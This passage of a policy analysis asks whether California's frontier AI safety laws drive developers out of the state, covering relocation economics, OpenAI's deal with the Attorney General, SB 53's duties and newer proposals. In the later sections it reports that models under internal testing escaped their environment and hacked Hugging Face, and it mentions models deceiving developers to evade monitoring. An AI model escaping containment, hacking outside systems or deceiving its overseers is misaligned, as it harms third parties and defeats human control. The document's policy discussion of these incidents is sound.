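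Changing a company's state of incorporation means even less for jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations with their headquarters in San Francisco. Lofgren warned that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions", but many had done so from the start.

### Which rules a move can end

A rule gives a company or employee a reason to move only if it depends on where they are. Income tax depends mainly on where people live and work, and a state's overtime law depends on where they do the work. A rule on products depends on where the customers are, and customers usually stay when the company leaves.

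| Rule | Depends mainly on | Effect of moving away |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | Where a person lives and works | Ends most of the tax |
| Overtime law | Where an employee works | Ends it for work done elsewhere |
| Corporate tax divided by payroll | Where staff work | Falls as staff leave |
| Corporate tax divided by sales | Where customers are | None while sales continue |
| Vehicle emission and privacy rules | Where customers are | None while sales continue |
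| SB 1047's release duties | Where users or the company are | Little while sales continue |
| SB 1047's duties before training | Unclear in the text | Might end them |

Research on factories supports this distinction. Under the federal Clean Air Act, polluting plants face stricter controls in counties where the air is dirtier than the national standard. A manufacturer can avoid those controls by building in a cleaner county and still sell to the same customers. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared polluting industries in the two kinds of county between 1972 and 1987. The strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output relative to the others.

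Greenstone's figures exaggerate the national loss because they count relocated jobs twice, just as the study of investment after the GDPR counted relocated money twice. They are still strong evidence that industry moves when moving lets it avoid the rules. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found in 2000 that the stricter rules reduced the number of new polluting plants in those counties by 26% to 45%. Companies can redirect a new plant more easily than they can move an old one, because they don't have to abandon a building or dismiss a workforce.

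Comparisons between whole states have found less of an effect. Arik Levinson concluded in 1996 that differences between states' environmental rules did not systematically affect where most manufacturers built new plants. State averages may hide strict local rules, or the differences may have been too small to outweigh wages, transport and access to customers.

Opponents of SB 1047 can apply this research and the tax studies to the bill's pre-training duties, which a developer might have avoided by leaving California. Those duties would have had to be expensive to cause much movement. Moretti and Wilson found that when a state let companies keep 10% more of their profits after tax, the average multistate company increased the share of its star scientists working there by 0.7 percentage points. On a crude reading, duties that cost a company 1% of its profits and applied only in California would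 shift less than one in a thousand of its star scientists. The estimate could be too low for a young industry that is still choosing where to put its next laboratory.

The findings on personal income tax do not apply to SB 1047, because the bill did not tax engineers' salaries. An engineer who disliked the bill would have gained nothing by moving to Seattle while keeping the same employer. OpenAI's warning that engineers would leave makes sense only if their employers moved first, hired less, or became less attractive places to work.

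### Tesla, SpaceX and X

Elon Musk has moved more prominent companies out of California than anyone else, and his reasons have varied. In May 2020, when Alameda County's pandemic rules kept Tesla's Fremont factory closed, Musk called this the final straw and threatened to move the company's headquarters to Texas or Nevada. The factory reopened within days. When Tesla announced its headquarters' move to Austin in October 2021, Musk blamed expensive housing, long commutes and the lack of room to expand around Fremont.

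Tesla therefore carried out the 2020 threat about 17 months later, but gave a different reason. It could have escaped a local order to close its factory by moving the factory, but it kept building cars in Fremont. In February 2023 it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. The move to Austin changed where Tesla's executives were based and where it grew fastest, but thousands of engineers and factory workers stayed in California.

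In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from Hawthorne to southern Texas, and that the social network X would move its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin. He was responding to a new Californian law that barred school districts from requiring teachers to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. The law did not regulate either company's business, so moving brought them no legal relief. SpaceX kept building rockets in Hawthorne. X closed its San Francisco office but moved the staff to San Jose and Palo Alto, also in California.

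These cases complicate any forecast based on costs. A founder who controls a company can move its headquarters out of anger or political conviction, and a safety law could provoke that reaction even if it cost little. SB 1047 did not provoke it in Musk, who endorsed the bill in August 2024, a month after announcing that SpaceX and X would leave California.

### OpenAI and the Attorney General

OpenAI came closer than any other frontier developer to explicitly threatening to leave California, but over its corporate structure rather than safety legislation. It began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company that could give investors shares. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving if the state obstructed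 the change. Funding of $19 billion depended on the outcome, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud of being based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). This denial and the Wall Street Journal report can both be true, since executives can discuss a move without planning one. SB 53 was before the Legislature at the time, but the reported discussions concerned OpenAI's restructuring.

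Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape Attorney General Bonta's authority, which extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as stated in the agreement he later signed with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). To have a good chance of ending that authority, OpenAI would have had to move its charitable assets out of the state and give up its business there. Bonta could also have sued before OpenAI moved. Even after a move, OpenAI's restructuring would still have needed to satisfy Delaware's attorney general.

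In the end, OpenAI bargained with a promise to stay. Asianet Newsable, citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bonta on a call that he wanted to keep the company in California and would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the plan. Bonta agreed on 27 October 2025 not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, and to keep hiring and adding offices there.

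The promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and the nonprofit can approve a move of either headquarters after giving the Attorney General 21 days' written notice. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics had concerns about the wider deal. Even so, OpenAI would now find it harder to threaten to leave over a safety law, because it would be going back on a signed commitment to the official who enforces that law.

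The agreement also states that OpenAI has grown "in large part because California is its home", and mentions access to talent and ideas. OpenAI was seeking the Attorney General's approval, so it had good reason to flatter the state. Still, Marshall and Moretti would give the same explanation for staying, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 warning that SB 1047 would drive engineers away.

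### The billionaire tax

The clearest recent case of people leaving California because of a proposed law involves its richest residents. A health workers' union proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Voters would not decide on it until November, so billionaires who wanted to be sure of avoiding the tax had to leave before they knew whether it would pass.

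Six of California's 214 billionaires announced that they had left in time, Fortune (2026) reported in March, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and the investor Peter Thiel. The Hoover Institution estimated that the six held $536 billion, nearly 30% of all billionaire wealth in the state, and its researchers suspected that others had left without announcing it. Predictions that few billionaires would leave and that much of the tax base would leave were therefore both correct.

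Larry Page stood to avoid nearly $15 billion in tax by leaving California, and had spent $173 million on homes in Miami (Lake, 2026, *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*). The homes cost little more than 1% of the possible tax bill, and he could keep or resell them. No AI developer could have hoped for such a return from leaving California to avoid SB 1047.

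The founders' moves mostly involved legal filings. Fox Business' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin joins California exodus* reported that more than 45 Californian companies linked to Page filed to leave the state or become inactive in December 2025, and that several connected with Brin became Nevada entities. Both men still had homes in California. Fortune (2026) reported that Page's family office, which manages his wealth, had also left. These entities may hold billions of dollars, but they employ few people compared with Google, which kept its headquarters in Mountain View.

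Jobs could still follow founders who move. Burleigh (2026) reported that by July 2026 Google was taking more office space in Miami while its founders bought houses there. Companies expand in several cities at once, so this alone does not show that jobs left California. If Google's later projects went to Miami because its founders lived there, the effect would take years to appear.

Palmer Luckey, a founder of the defence company Anduril with a fortune of $5.9 billion, opposed the tax but chose to stay in California, according to Burleigh's *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California* (2026). Sergey Brin moved and also fought the tax. He bought a $42 million home on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and spent more than $100 million on the campaign against the measure, according to Croucher's *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (2026). Voters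 rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% after opponents spent $378 million, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). They also approved a ban on future taxes of this kind, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

Economists disagreed about what the departures would cost. Emmanuel Saez, who helped design the tax, and his colleagues expected it to raise about $100 billion with little loss of income tax. Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros of the Hoover Institution expected it to raise about $30 billion, but calculated a net loss of $38.9 billion after counting the future income tax the state would lose from those who left. The state's Legislative Analyst expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and possibly a continuing loss of less than $1 billion a year.

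Better evidence on the wider economy comes from Scandinavia. Croucher cites a study that found each percentage point added to the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%, but investment by only 0.07%. Owners can leave while their companies operate much as before. But moving from California to Nevada is much easier than emigrating from Sweden, so more Californians might leave.

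Governor Newsom opposed the tax and publicly warned that it would drive rich residents away. He did not make the same argument about developers in his message vetoing SB 1047. He may have found it less convincing for a safety law, or preferred other reasons.

### When a threat to leave is credible

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between two responses to an unwelcome policy: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change it. A company can use the possibility of exit to strengthen its voice. Legislators cannot see the company's estimates of what leaving would cost, so the company has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to leave.

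A threat to leave is credible if the company would still gain by leaving after the law had passed, when the threat could no longer affect the outcome. Page's departure easily met that test because he could end a huge liability at little cost, and he acted ten months before the vote. A threat from OpenAI in 2025 would have failed it, because moving would have disrupted the company without clearly ending the Attorney General's power over it. Most threats to relocate over SB 1047 would also have failed, because a developer that kept its Californian customers would have kept most of its duties under the bill.

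A legislator who hears a company's threat to leave can ask which legal duty the company would escape by moving and what it has already done to prepare. Signing a lease in Austin, getting staff to agree to transfer, or filing with a regulator takes money or effort, so these steps are better evidence than a letter that the company intends to move. They are not conclusive, because a rich company can rent an office as a bargaining tactic.

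Threats to expand elsewhere deserve more attention than threats to leave. A developer can gradually put its next 500 researchers in New York or London without asking anyone in San Francisco to move. Manufacturers responded to the Clean Air Act this way. But opening a laboratory elsewhere does not end duties that depend on sales or a headquarters in California. Even this cheaper move would therefore make sense as a response to a safety law only if the law regulated the research itself or the company expected stricter rules to follow.

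## What developers did after SB 53 became law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the departures that opponents of SB 1047 predicted have not happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California, AI companies have rented more offices in San Francisco, and OpenAI has asked the state for a stricter law. But SB 53 requires so little that a developer could dislike it and still have no good reason to move, so its first eleven months are limited evidence about whether a stricter law would make developers leave.

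### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and the protections. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

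The framework covers only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

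When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. This addresses much of the business associations' 2024 complaint about confidentiality.

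The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its report would not face this fine.

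A large developer can also incur the penalty for breaking a promise in its own framework, even if the act did not require that promise. A company worried about this legal risk can easily reduce it by promising less, which is far cheaper than moving to Texas.

### How the two bills differ

SB 53 is lighter partly because the tech industry's lobbying weakened it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same change in several states, where bills written after the SB 1047 controversy put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

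| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft, ability to shut the model down | No safety condition |
| Before release | Test for critical harm, take reasonable care, hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a report, on release day at the latest |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audit every year | Describe any use of outside assessors |
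| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a later violation, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, even if nobody was at risk |
| Damages | Attorney General could seek them without a fixed limit | None under the act, though ordinary negligence law still applies |

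For a model with $1 billion of training compute, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, since the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a missing document even if no one was harmed.

The opponents' main fears in 2024 concerned provisions that are minimal or absent in SB 53. A company that stays in California under SB 53 has shown that it can tolerate publishing documents and reporting incidents, but not that it would accept a yearly audit or let a court decide after a disaster whether it had been careful enough. Companies also helped to soften SB 53, so their tolerance of it is unsurprising.

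### Headquarters, offices and data centres

San Francisco had 23 AI companies in 2022, with about 1.1 million square feet of offices. By August 2026 it had roughly 413, occupying 8.5 million square feet, about a tenth of the city's office space. These counts come from the property newsletter CRE Daily, reported in Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account For 10% Of San Francisco’s Office Space* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI led the expansion.

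Most of that growth probably came before SB 53 took effect, so it mainly shows how attractive the city was without the law. AI companies had committed to another 2.4 million square feet during 2026, which is better evidence of whether they planned to stay. The property firm JLL estimated that they were looking for more than 2 million on top of that. Office leases usually last for years, so a company that expected to leave soon would have had little reason to sign one.

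The average AI company in these counts occupied about 48,000 square feet in 2022 and 21,000 in 2026, so the newcomers were mostly small. This fits poorly with the prediction that regulation would discourage start-ups. However, some of the newcomers may be older software companies that now call themselves AI companies, and cheap space may have helped attract them, since about a third of the city's offices were empty. Allwork.Space also reported that companies wanted to be close to San Francisco's engineers and investors, and that some research and hardware work was moving into the city from elsewhere in the region. The advantages of a cluster seem to have mattered more to these companies than any worry about SB 53.

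The leasing boom could still hide a loss. Suppose SB 53 had deterred AI companies from signing one in twenty of the leases they would otherwise have signed in 2026. Without the law, they would have leased about 2.5 million square feet instead of 2.4 million. The total wouldn't reveal that difference, because there is no California without SB 53 to compare it with.

The closest thing to a relocation came in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, when Texas-based SpaceX bought Elon Musk's xAI, whose main office was in Palo Alto. Musk attributed the purchase to his plan to put data centres into orbit. It is not clear that a Texan owner would free xAI from the act, which has no exemption for companies with an out-of-state parent and counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold. xAI responded to another Californian AI law, on disclosing training data, by suing the state.

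Developers train many of their models outside California. The main site of OpenAI's Stargate data centre project is in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built its largest data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Both projects were under way before the Legislature passed SB 53, and these centres need huge amounts of land and electricity, so the law is unlikely to explain their locations. Most of the people who design the models had stayed in California, so counting training runs alone might wrongly suggest that the industry had left.

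### Jobs and investment

California's share of national AI jobs and investment is a better test than the growth of AI office space in San Francisco, because the state could have grown quickly and still lost ground to others. Figures from before the law took effect provide a baseline. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said California had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8% for Texas and 5.8% for New York. It also said Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups that year.

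The jobs figure is a loose measure of frontier AI because it also counts jobs such as running a bank's fraud detection software. California's share of these postings was about a third higher than its share of the population, but its lead in frontier research is far greater. If a few hundred top researchers moved to New York, it would matter a great deal to the industry but barely change California's share of postings.

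Investors have continued to fund the largest developers SB 53 covers. In the first three months of 2026, OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round and Anthropic completed a $30 billion one. Anthropic still had its headquarters in San Francisco when it went public in November.

With rounds this big, California's share of funding is a poor measure of how its start-ups are doing. If Bay Area start-ups and start-ups elsewhere each raised $20 billion, the Bay Area's share would be 50%. If one large Bay Area company then raised $100 billion, the share would rise to 86%. If half of the local start-ups' money then moved to New York, the share would fall only to 79%, still far above the original 50%. To test the venture capitalists' 2024 warning properly, an economist would have to leave out the few largest rounds and compare the rest across states. The money raised by OpenAI and Anthropic is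 evidence only against the more extreme claim that investors would desert California's AI industry as a whole.

Newsom has overstated what the figures show. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he wrote that SB 53 and the state's other technology laws proved that growth was "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". According to the order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, the same number he gave in 2024. If this is a new count, California's share has held steady through two years of new AI laws. But the order does not date the count, and it may repeat an old one. Growth after a law took effect can show that the law did not stop growth, but it cannot rule out that the law slowed it.

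Some expansion outside California would have happened under any law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in New York and London, where they can be near customers and hire people who don't want to live in San Francisco. They are unlikely to have chosen New York to avoid SB 53, since New York has passed a similar law.

### Models available to Californians

Since SB 53 became law, no frontier developer is known to have released a model to other Americans while withholding it from Californians. OpenAI and Anthropic list where their services are available by country, and both lists include the United States as a whole. People would probably notice a missing model quickly, because a frontier model has millions of users in California, many of them programmers and journalists who try new releases within hours. A missing feature would be easier to overlook, as the gap in Google's Ask Photos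 was at first.

Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California" has not come true so far, but SB 53 is a poor test of it because the act's reporting duty does not depend on having Californian users. A company that sold a new model in Nevada and blocked it in California would lose the Californian revenue and, on the act's wording, still have to publish the report. Delaying the release would not help either, because the developer can publish the report on the day of release.

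The related prediction, that developers would release fewer open models, has more support. Meta kept the first of its new Muse models closed in 2026, unlike its Llama models. SB 53 probably had little to do with it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in July 2025, before the act passed, that the company would have to be careful about which models it opened. The act also does not make a developer liable for what other people do with altered copies of its models. That liability was the main reason to expect fewer open models under SB 1047.

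### Safety frameworks and the Hugging Face hack

Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in Washington state rather than California, published their frameworks in February 2025. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic also had frameworks before SB 53 passed, and Anthropic published a separate one in December 2025 to meet the new law. The Legislature wrote in the act that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". Publication is therefore weak evidence that the law changed developers' behaviour, but good evidence that complying was a small burden. Because developers in Washington publish the same kind of document as those in California, a company would also gain no obvious advantage by moving there.

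In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation. Even if the accusation was right, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would have been negligible for a company that raised $122 billion the next month.

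In a more serious case in late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the model-hosting website Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. The state said OpenAI's incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

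Under the act's definitions, a hack by an escaped model could fall below the reporting threshold. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining possibility is that a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This can trigger a report if nobody designed the test to provoke the deception and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

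SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Pho reported that Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill.

SB 53's incident-reporting duty did not apply to the hack, the most prominent incident of the law's first year, which shows how little the law had required of developers by the summer of 2026. If companies stay in California under a duty they have rarely had to perform, that is little evidence of how they would react to one that applied often. More information should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews.

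### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI warned Wiener that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. On 21 August 2026, it publicly asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had also once opposed SB 53, and it was the first major developer to call for changes to the act.

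OpenAI wanted the act to cover frontier models while developers are training or evaluating them. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls. The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had revealed without being legally required to.

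The request bears on relocation because it concerns duties that apply before release. Under SB 1047, a developer might have escaped such duties by moving its staff and training to another state. A company that was planning to leave California, or that thought rules on training would drive its competitors' researchers out of the state, would have had little reason to propose more of them. OpenAI had also signed a promise to the Attorney General in October 2025 to keep its headquarters in California.

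OpenAI had its own reasons to propose the amendment. It had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and it could hope that a narrow amendment would head off a broader one. Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed similar escapes, would have to do the same monitoring. The proposal also did not include SB 1047's audits or unlimited damages, so OpenAI could support it and still believe that its 2024 warning about that bill had been right.

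The change fits OpenAI's wider strategy. The company has endorsed the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In September it negotiated over a California chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) suggested in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that this law could also set a national standard. A company that wants one set of rules for the whole country gains more from helping to write California's than from leaving the state.

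### New York and Illinois

By mid-2026, developers had fewer large states without a frontier AI law to choose from. New York already had its RAISE Act, and Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Like California and New York, Illinois imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, but it also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law applies from January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

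Illinois has adopted an audit requirement, one of the main duties in SB 1047 that California dropped. A developer that left California to avoid a future audit requirement there would still face one in Illinois if it kept its Illinois customers. Leaving would spare it only the extra work, if any, that California required.

The three states together produce about a quarter of America's economic output. The developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion in American revenue and a 50% margin, would therefore lose about $1.25 billion a year in profit by withdrawing from all three, compared with $714 million by withdrawing from California alone.

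The laws are similar enough for a company to treat them largely as one. MultiState found their definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical apart from Illinois's audits. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites the release of a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework, expressly designed to fit all three laws, as a sign that the industry may be adapting to a common state standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. Carmakers got similar uniformity from a federal statute that made other states copy California's rules exactly. AI developers have it only because three legislatures chose similar wording, which any of them could later change. Levi and colleagues already call the state laws an emerging patchwork.

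SB 53 only partly explains the spread of similar measures to other states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, and later amended it to match SB 53 more closely. In New York, then, California influenced the final wording more than the decision to regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that legislators have proposed similar measures in Michigan and Massachusetts.

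Some free-market critics have also become more favorable to this kind of law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A year earlier, another AEI author had opposed New York's original bill. The two positions are compatible because that bill, like SB 1047, would have required audits, which SB 53 does not.

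A developer that wants to avoid these laws in its home state could move its headquarters to Texas or Florida, but it would still have customers in California, New York and Illinois. The spread of similar laws therefore weakens the case for withholding a model from California more than it weakens the case for relocating, which was already poor under a law as light as SB 53.

### The return of stricter proposals

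After the summer's hacks, California began to reconsider requirements that Newsom had vetoed. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His executive order of 18 September asked officials to study whether large developers should have to host independent evaluators in their labs, have their safety documents verified, and build a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047.

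The officials' recommendations, published on 18 November, went beyond SB 1047 in several ways. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reported that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

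No frontier developer is known to have threatened to leave California over the order or the recommendations. If the flight argument were still a standard response to demanding rules, it should have reappeared within days. Its absence is a little surprising, since business associations used it so quickly in 2024, but the recommendations weren't binding, and companies had little reason to use up political influence before they saw a bill. The hacks had also made it a bad time to complain about safety rules. Newsom's order says some company leaders were themselves inviting stricter regulation.

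Lawmakers introduced the first bills on 7 December, the opening day of the new legislative session. They proposed safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring, would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. It would also cap the computing power they use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

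A cap on research would give developers a much better reason to move than SB 53 does. They could not comply by publishing a document, and the cap would slow the work they compete on. If it applied only to research in California, a company could escape it by building its next models in Texas, much as manufacturers avoided strict air pollution rules by opening plants in cleaner counties. If it applied to every company that sells models to Californians, moving would help far less, though a court might doubt that the state could control research in Texas that way.
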